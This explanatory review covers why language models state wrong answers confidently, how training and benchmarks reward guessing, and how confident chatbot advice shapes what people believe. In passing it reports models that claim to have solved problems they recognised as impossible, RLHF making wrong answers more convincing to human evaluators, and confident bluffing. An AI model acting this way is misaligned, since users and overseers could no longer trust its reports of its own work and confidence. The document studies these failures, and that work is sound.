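# Deception of users and overreliance on fluent, confident answers from language models

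## What Augenstein and colleagues warned of, and in what sense users are deceived

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting which words should follow a prompt. Some of this text contains *hallucinations*, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. *Fluency* is how smoothly and naturally a text reads, whether or not it is true. Readers tend to take fluent prose and a confident tone as signs that a writer knows the subject, so they can mistake a hallucination written this way for fact.

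*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the danger with an attorney who presented a court with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawsuit was *Mata v. Avianca*, in federal court in Manhattan. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten items of fabricated case law from the case. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

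*Overtrust* is believing that a system is more accurate than it is, whereas *overreliance* is acting on or repeating its answer when it is wrong. A lawyer who overtrusts ChatGPT can still avoid overreliance by looking up every case before filing and removing the invented ones. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. This demands more than avoiding overreliance, which someone can do by ignoring everything a chatbot writes.

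According to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Eleven months earlier, the total was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. However, the 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, well above the roughly 712 in the database at the end of 2025. Older cases evidently enter the database late, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

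Charlotin himself thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The count cannot show how common overreliance is, because it covers only the fabrications that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It also misses errors that a search for the citation will not expose. Hicks describes briefs that cite a real case for a point the case does not support, or that rely on a decision a court has since set aside.

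### The paper and its revision

The 2023 preprint has eighteen authors. Most work at universities, but they include staff of the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Pagella Politica and a researcher at Meta. They collected other people's findings, named the risks and proposed an agenda, but ran no experiment of their own, so the strength of each warning depends on the studies behind it.

Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) revised the piece for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and lengthened its title to *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models and opportunities for fact-checking*. The longer title reflects the main change of emphasis in the abstract, which gives more weight to the tasks in which language models can help fact-checkers. The list of risks also changed, according to a table from the journal version that Augenstein (2024) presented in a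 conference talk, *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*. "Undersourcing" became "citation gaps". Outdated knowledge and poor grounding in facts gained their own rows, while private use, ease of access and public perception have none. Augenstein and colleagues still express concern about public perception, writing that models can mislead at scale because people use them in place of physicians and encounter them in search engines, where they expect accuracy.

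For the question of why people believe chatbots, the 2023 list is the more useful one.

### What makes the answers easy to believe

Augenstein and colleagues write that a confident tone often makes chatbots appear as "authoritative liars". They attribute this to missing *hedges*, phrases that signal doubt, such as "I am not sure, but". In one of their examples, from an expert evaluation, ChatGPT gave a definitive answer about dialysis for lithium poisoning, a matter on which there is no full agreement. The answer made the matter seem more settled than it is, which is a fault even if the answer was correct.

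Fluent style is a separate factor. Chatbots write in the first person and sometimes digress as people do, which encourages users to treat them as people. The preprint also draws on psychological research in which fluency affected what people judged to be true, even when they were intelligent or already knew otherwise. That research predates chatbots, but later experiments directly measured how chatbot answers affect belief.

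Users can also be misled by the halo effect, the tendency to infer from one good quality that the rest must be good too. A user who gets excellent help with an essay may assume the same system is reliable on medicine. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with training data from before 2019, which may have no information about COVID-19 and still answer questions about it during a health crisis.

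The attorney appears in the preprint's discussion of public perception. Many people think of a chatbot as an improved search engine or a store of knowledge they can query. A search engine returns a set of links, and differences among them warn users that a question may be open. Users don't get that warning from a chatbot's single answer. People who learned to trust search engines extend that trust to chatbots, which work differently.

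All of these factors raise trust without raising accuracy. Two others weaken the checks that would ordinarily catch an error, and the more obvious is missing sources. The preprint cites a 2023 audit of generative search engines in which nearly half of the generated sentences had no citation, and only three-quarters of those with a citation were supported by it. Roughly four sentences in ten therefore had a citation that supported them.

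Private use is a less obvious problem and may matter more. Fact-checkers find and correct false claims by watching what spreads, so they miss a false answer in a private chat, where it may sit among many true statements. Fact-checking organisations run WhatsApp tiplines where users can ask for a check, but Augenstein and colleagues warn that AI-generated content could overwhelm this manual process. Tiplines also help only people who already doubt what they have read, and a fluent, confident answer gives users little reason to doubt it.

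### The remedies, and what has aged

Augenstein and colleagues recommend *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system fetches documents and uses them to write its answer. They also discuss methods for correcting individual facts inside a model, and comparing several answers to the same question, on the assumption that fabricated details will vary more than facts the model has learned. They also want better tests of factuality, clear notices about a chatbot's limits, regulation and public education. They see a risk in public education, since people who learn to be sceptical may lose trust in credible sources too.

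Retrieval has not solved the problem. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Parts of the preprint's diagnosis now look dated. Its accuracy figures, such as 36% for ChatGPT on one set of medical questions, describe models that developers have long since replaced. Chat assistants now search the web and cite what they find, so the complaint about missing sources no longer applies in its original form. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites work on "attribution gaps", in which assistants write many responses without fetching any page, or fetch many pages and cite few.

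The most dated claim is that language models lack ways to express uncertainty. Researchers were already asking for models that could do this when GPT-3 was current. In a call for research proposals from that period, Owain Evans described the ideal reply to a hard question as an admission of doubt, then a claim, then a percentage for the model's confidence in it. By 2024, Augenstein's table listed communication of uncertainty among the existing solutions. Later work found that models hold usable information about their own confidence, so the question now is how good their expressed confidence is.

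Two properties matter there, and a model can have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that puts 60% on every answer and gets 60% of them right has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and its percentages don't help a user decide which answers to check. When confidence is very low, it may be better for a model or a person to *abstain*, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

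### Whether it is deception if nobody intends it

In their preprint, Augenstein and colleagues write that chatbot text can "deceive readers". They do not address whether a program that predicts words can deceive anyone, which depends on what "deceive" means.

On the strict reading, deception requires intent. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues first quote a definition in which the deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve some further goal, and then turn to another definition. ChatGPT deceived the attorney in the strict sense only if it internally represented the cases as fictitious and was trying to make the attorney believe they were real. An invented citation doesn't show that it did. The strict reading usefully separates models that make mistakes from models that scheme, which call for different responses,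 but it doesn't help the person who ends up with the false belief.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Evans and co-authors on standards for what AI systems assert, loosens the requirement. It puts AI "lies" in quotation marks and explains them as falsehoods that are "actively selected for". Suppose a developer uses a *reward model*, a model that has learned from human preferences to score another model's answers during training. If people prefer confident answers and the reward model scores those answers higher, training can favour confident falsehoods even though neither the developer nor the chatbot set out to mislead. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, but the definition gives investigators something to look for besides a motive.

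Zhan and colleagues go further and judge deception by its effect. They borrow the term *banal deception* from the media scholar Natale to describe false beliefs that arise, without any intent by the machine, from the setting in which people use a technology and from their own mental shortcuts. People ordinarily accept what they hear as true until something seems wrong, and a humanlike chatbot gives them little reason to doubt it. Designers can exploit this tendency, so the machine's lack of intent does not remove their responsibility.

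Their 2025 study surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed twelve of them. The deceptive outputs that respondents reported most often were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%). Interviewees grew more cautious after such experiences, though some came to trust the system more as they found it useful. The percentages include only errors that people noticed, so they miss any deception that fully succeeded. The category is also very broad, since counting every oversimplification as deceptive would include a good deal of ordinary teaching.

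A third answer is that the output is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Augenstein and colleagues cite an essay by Bergstrom and Ogbunu, *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, when they warn that the term "hallucination" may mislead and encourages people to see chatbots as human. Researchers at the University of Glasgow developed the charge in 2024, arguing that a system built to predict the next word is indifferent to truth, much like a student bluffing through a seminar. On this view even a correct answer is bullshit, because the system produces it with the same indifference.

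Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and chatbots do not. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting. Routledge adds that a system can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

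The point about motive is weaker than it looks, because the definition can drop motive and keep indifference to truth. The compass example is a stronger objection, because a system whose accuracy depends on its training is not indifferent to truth in any sense that matters to a user. The remaining charge is narrower and quite close to the preprint's worry about tone. A model tracks truth indirectly, and more reliably on some questions than on others, but its answers may sound equally confident on all of them.

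An answer that misleads users puts them at risk whatever the cause. The attorney would have been in the same position before the judge whether ChatGPT's answer came from an intent to deceive, a mistake, or indifference to the truth. Intent and indifference matter when someone has to decide what to fix.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Fixing the problem depends on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty that the preprint does not draw. A system is *truthful* if it avoids false statements about the world, and *honest* if it says what its own internal state supports, including how sure it is. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but not truthful. If it says the Earth is round in order to score well on a science quiz, it is truthful but not honest.

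*Truthful AI* concentrates on truthfulness, which is practical to assess because an outsider can compare a statement with the facts without first working out what a machine believes. The paper also proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods, meaning false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be wrong. This standard fits the invented court cases better than lying does, because it depends on what the system should have been able to detect and doesn't require a motive.

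The flat-Earth example is complicated by confidence, because a model may assert something flatly while assigning it only a moderate probability of being true. For example, a user might ask whether any court has allowed a certain kind of claim, and the model might reply with a firm yes and a case name despite that uncertainty.

| | The model has the confidence it expresses | The model lacks the confidence it expresses |
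|---|---|---|
| **The statement is true** | Truthful and honest: it knows, and says so | Truthful but not honest: a lucky guess that sounds like knowledge |
| **The statement is false** | Honest but not truthful: a sincere mistake | Neither: a bluff |

The user sees the same sort of firm sentence whether the answer is right or wrong, and whether it is well supported or a guess. A test that only marks answers right or wrong can't distinguish supported answers from guesses, so it counts a lucky guess as a success. The lucky guess does harm later, because the user learns from it to rely on the firm tone.

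Bluffs and sincere mistakes need different fixes. A bluffing model had grounds for doubt and could have hedged or abstained, so training it to report its confidence would help. That training does nothing for a sincere mistake, because the model would report high confidence and still be wrong. Fixing a sincere mistake takes better information or an outside check. Even a well-calibrated model makes some sincere mistakes, since about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong.

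All of this assumes that a model has an internal state that its words can match or misrepresent. Evans concedes that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe something. If GPT-3 can predict that a scientist would answer yes and a layperson no, it is not obvious that GPT-3 "knows" the answer is yes. If the strongest form of the bullshit charge were right, the table's two columns would no longer be distinct, because the model would have no confidence to misreport. Experiments can help settle whether they are distinct, since researchers can look for signals, inside a model or in its repeated answers, that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

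## Why language models state wrong answers confidently, and how training for honesty tries to change that

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages. *Pretraining* fits a model to a huge body of text, which by itself causes some errors. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Post-training could teach a model to admit what it does not know, but common ways of scoring answers teach it to guess.

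### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Errors in training data can cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model can be expected to make mistakes like this even without such errors.

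Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose half of a collection of statements comes from the training text and half consists of random falsehoods. A language model can sort them by labelling as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above some cutoff. If it sorts badly, it is giving too much probability to falsehoods or too little to truths, and either way it will write falsehoods. The formula is:

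error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, no pattern reveals it, and sorting is close to a coin toss. With a sorting error rate near one half, the formula puts the model's error rate near 100% if it gives a date.

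A developer can estimate how many such facts there are by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings were of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings should be of new species. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, the largest of which is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and half a point with a billion. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times in the training data.

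This does not explain invented citations well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the work published in *Nature*, notes that publications tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. It suggests that these errors come from the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Better models can reduce errors of this kind. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text in chunks instead of letters, but the later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better reasoning cannot recover facts that were never in the training data, such as a particular person's birthday.

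The proof also implies that a model that never erred would have to be miscalibrated. Here, "calibrated" means that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match the text it learned from. It does not refer to the confidence a chatbot expresses to a user. A chatbot that says "I don't know" more often than people do in writing is miscalibrated in this sense, but it can be more honest as a result. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

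### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give a model no reason to abstain. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

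They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and stating it in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects). A model with 60% confidence would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same guess would average 0.6.

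| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues argue that the confidence threshold for answering can be adjusted to the task, in reply to the objection that a model that abstains is less useful. An invented capacity limit for a lift could do far more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little. Someone brainstorming can set the threshold at zero to get the model's best guess.

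An experiment in the *Nature* paper gives the objection some practical support. Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The paper reports accuracy and a score equal to right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

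| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed some right answers from every model, but considerably more wrong ones. GPT-5's right answers fell by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30. Developers would therefore reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they subtracted errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. The no-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

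This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that benchmarks cause models to state guesses as fact, because the experiment changed prompts and scoring without training any models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical problem with the proposal, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. The scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers, which users often need.

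### Raters and reward models that penalise doubt

Hedged answers do badly in another part of post-training, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a developer trains a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Researchers have tested whether RLHF favours confident answers, a possibility raised in the previous section.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Relying on the Unreliable*, testing nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The models did so more often when prompted to, but 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. The researchers then compared models at different stages of training and examined reward models and the human ratings used to train them. They identified RLHF as a key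 contributor to the overconfidence and found that the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

Reward models still have this bias, according to Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, including the top-ranked one on a leading benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers without changing their content. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, since needless doubt makes a right answer less useful, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding the hedge to the right answer also reduced their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

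Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple correction. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lay along that direction before the reward model scored the answer.

The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models without significantly harming their performance on a general benchmark. After it, each model preferred the plain answer on questions it had ranked correctly without hedges, and the hedged answer on questions it had ranked wrongly. The reward models therefore contained usable information about how likely they were to be wrong, which the bias against hedges had masked. All five are fairly small and openly available, so the result may not apply to the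 private reward models behind the leading chatbots.

RLHF can also make errors harder to catch, by rewarding a model for persuading its evaluators. Jiaxin Wen and co-authors reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators working under time limits, but did not make the model better at the tasks. This is a more serious problem than evaluators' dislike of hedges, because developers rely on evaluators to identify wrong answers.

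### Whether a model's words match its internal confidence

If the reward favours confident wording, a model's words may stop reflecting how sure it is. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it begins every reply with "The answer is", users can't tell that each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Researchers have since measured the gap between wording and internal confidence in real models.

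Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. They then averaged the model's confidence for each phrase, such as "I think". This tests whether a model uses a phrase consistently, even if people use it differently. For example, if a model used "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, a user could still learn to interpret the word.

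Within a single type of task, the models were reasonably consistent in how they used phrases to express confidence. The confidence behind a phrase in one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it in another with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was larger across different types of task, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but mainly because that model's phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence, so a user could learn little from which phrase it chose.

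Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the rank correlation for one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which words it uses to hedge. One limitation of their measure is that it counts a model as confident when it repeats the same mistake every time.

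People bring their own meanings to phrases like "very likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, then used them to interpret the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight model-dataset pairs, the human meanings helped to predict which answers were right. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. Both models are old by now, but the study identifies a problem that consistent wording alone cannot solve. A model may use "possible" for answers it is fairly sure of, while readers take the word as a warning.

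*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognise that a problem has no solution and still report that they have solved it. This is a failure of honesty in the sense of the previous section, because the answer contradicts relevant information the model had.

### Rules for honesty, and rewards that match them

Developers have written rules against stating wrong answers confidently. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI has also ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, in its guidance. Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, call this ranking vague.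 It is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1, so it cannot settle whether a model that is 60% confident should answer.

Written rules also compete with the rewards used in training. DeVilling points out that Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI method included truthfulness among its principles, but the human preference data still put helpfulness and harmlessness first. A rule about confidence won't have much effect unless the reward also depends on confidence.

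Mehul Damani and co-authors built such a reward in a 2025 paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which Kalai and colleagues cite. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60%, it receives 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100% instead, it receives 1 or −1, for an average of 0.2. Stating the true probability always gives the highest average, and that average rises with the chance of being right, so the reward still favors accurate answers. Damani and co-authors reported that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

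Confidence stated as a percentage is easy to score but sounds odd in conversation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewords a model's answers without retraining the model. The system estimates how confident a finished answer sounds and adjusts that estimate using records of which past answers were right. It then looks up hedges that convey the adjusted level and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Across five open models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%. Language models built the list of hedges and judged how confident each one sounds, so the method depends on those models interpreting hedges as people do.

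### How often current models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, chosen so that a leading model's failure would be surprising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about the factual questions people usually ask a chatbot.

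*Humanity's Last Exam*, at the other extreme, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models also state their confidence. According to figures from May 2026 in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44% correctly with a calibration error of 38%, meaning its stated confidence was typically off by roughly 38 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered slightly more correctly, at 46%, but had a calibration error of 51%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows that a model can answer more questions correctly than another while its stated confidence is less accurate.

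Neither test gives credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues gave credit for it in their SimpleQA experiment with models from late 2025, and stated the amount in the prompts. At 75% and 90% credit, which are equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for an error, all four models gave so many wrong answers that, without the consistency check, their scores on the penalty scale were negative. Each would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

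## How fluent and confident answers change what people believe

Language models can write like experts and supply names, dates and page numbers whether or not the content is right, so ways of judging a text that work well with human authors can mislead people who use chatbots.

### Why the usual cues fail

The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online. One is the authority of the source, which Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have. Another is style. People who talk like experts tend to have real expertise, because it is hard to learn a field's language without learning some of its content. A model trained on expert prose can reproduce the language without the content, so its style is poor evidence that it is right.

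The plausibility of an answer's content is a better guide to its accuracy than fluency or confidence, but it mainly helps readers reject wrong answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it wrote that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can tell that this is wrong because Popper and Lewis don't appear in the name. A plausible answer from a language model deserves less trust than the same answer from a person, because a person would normally signal a guess.

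Readers can also test a source by asking about things they already know. This works with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. It is less reliable with ChatGPT, which could explain a widely discussed topic like inductive risk well and then get the related but obscure thesis wrong. The test can even cause the error. When asked about the thesis at the start of a chat, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, but when asked after a question about inductive risk, it produced several paragraphs.

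The last method is to consult several sources. Asking a chatbot the same question afresh can also help, because agreement between its answers is evidence that they are right. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on about 53% of the questions it answered, and on 75% when it answered only if two attempts agreed. A quarter of the agreed answers were still wrong. Magnus thinks that asking again adds little, which is too pessimistic about asking afresh, and points out that one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real and was told that they were.

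Fluency may also affect belief more directly. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement *processing fluency*. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easy ones more often. The usual explanation is that people mistake ease for familiarity, and familiar statements are more often true. Ease is then a reasonable guide to truth, except when it comes from something unrelated, such as a legible colour or a model's polished prose. However, the experiment used isolated statements, and a small effect on how often people judge them true cannot by itself explain why someone would file a brief full of invented cases.

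*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which a conversational style increased trust even in wrong answers. In a 24-person experiment described in Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot*, participants rated confident answers as more credible, but some lost trust when the chatbot was very assertive and could not support what it had written. Confidence can apparently reduce trust, at least among people who look for supporting evidence.

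### When the advice may be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people to measure what they do with a chatbot's answers. The experiments used seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

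Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it or ignore it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure is too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make on their own. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The effect on accuracy is a fairer measure and was still large. Accuracy was 45.8% without a chatbot, 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right, and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

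Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. The third experiment asked participants for their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about equally sure whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Higher confidence still went with a somewhat better chance of being correct, so people still had some sense of when they might be mistaken. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

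Shaw and Nave then tried to change this behaviour. A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy, but participants were still much more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

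| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that financial incentives and feedback reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But incentives and feedback improved accuracy more on the puzzle people solved without a chatbot than on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points among people who had incentives and feedback, compared with 12 points in the control group. The difference between the groups may be noise, because each participant in this experiment solved only one puzzle without a chatbot, but there is no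 sign that incentives and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. Participants received the payments and feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### When the advice is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people abstain from answering in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that people rarely describe in text online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

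In Study 1a, people without AI abstained on 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model abstained on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used its recorded wrong answers instead. Abstention in that study fell from 44% to 3%.

Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants with nothing at stake, those without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 29.6, so on average they judged their own accuracy well. Those with access to AI answered 10% correctly and had an average confidence of 75.9. Some of them must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves.

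Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for abstaining. Study 3 repeated the comparison but reminded participants of the payment at every question and dropped the confidence ratings, in case the ratings had encouraged guessing. Study 4 displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
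|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI 5 to 7 points more accurate in all three studies. When they could choose whether to get advice, they also asked for it a little less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Payment had much less effect on abstention, which stayed below 10% whenever AI advice was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but found no significant evidence of this.

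Under these payments, participants should expect to gain from answering whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was a sensible way to earn money given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI's advice. In Study 3, paid participants with AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, so they lost around 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without AI.

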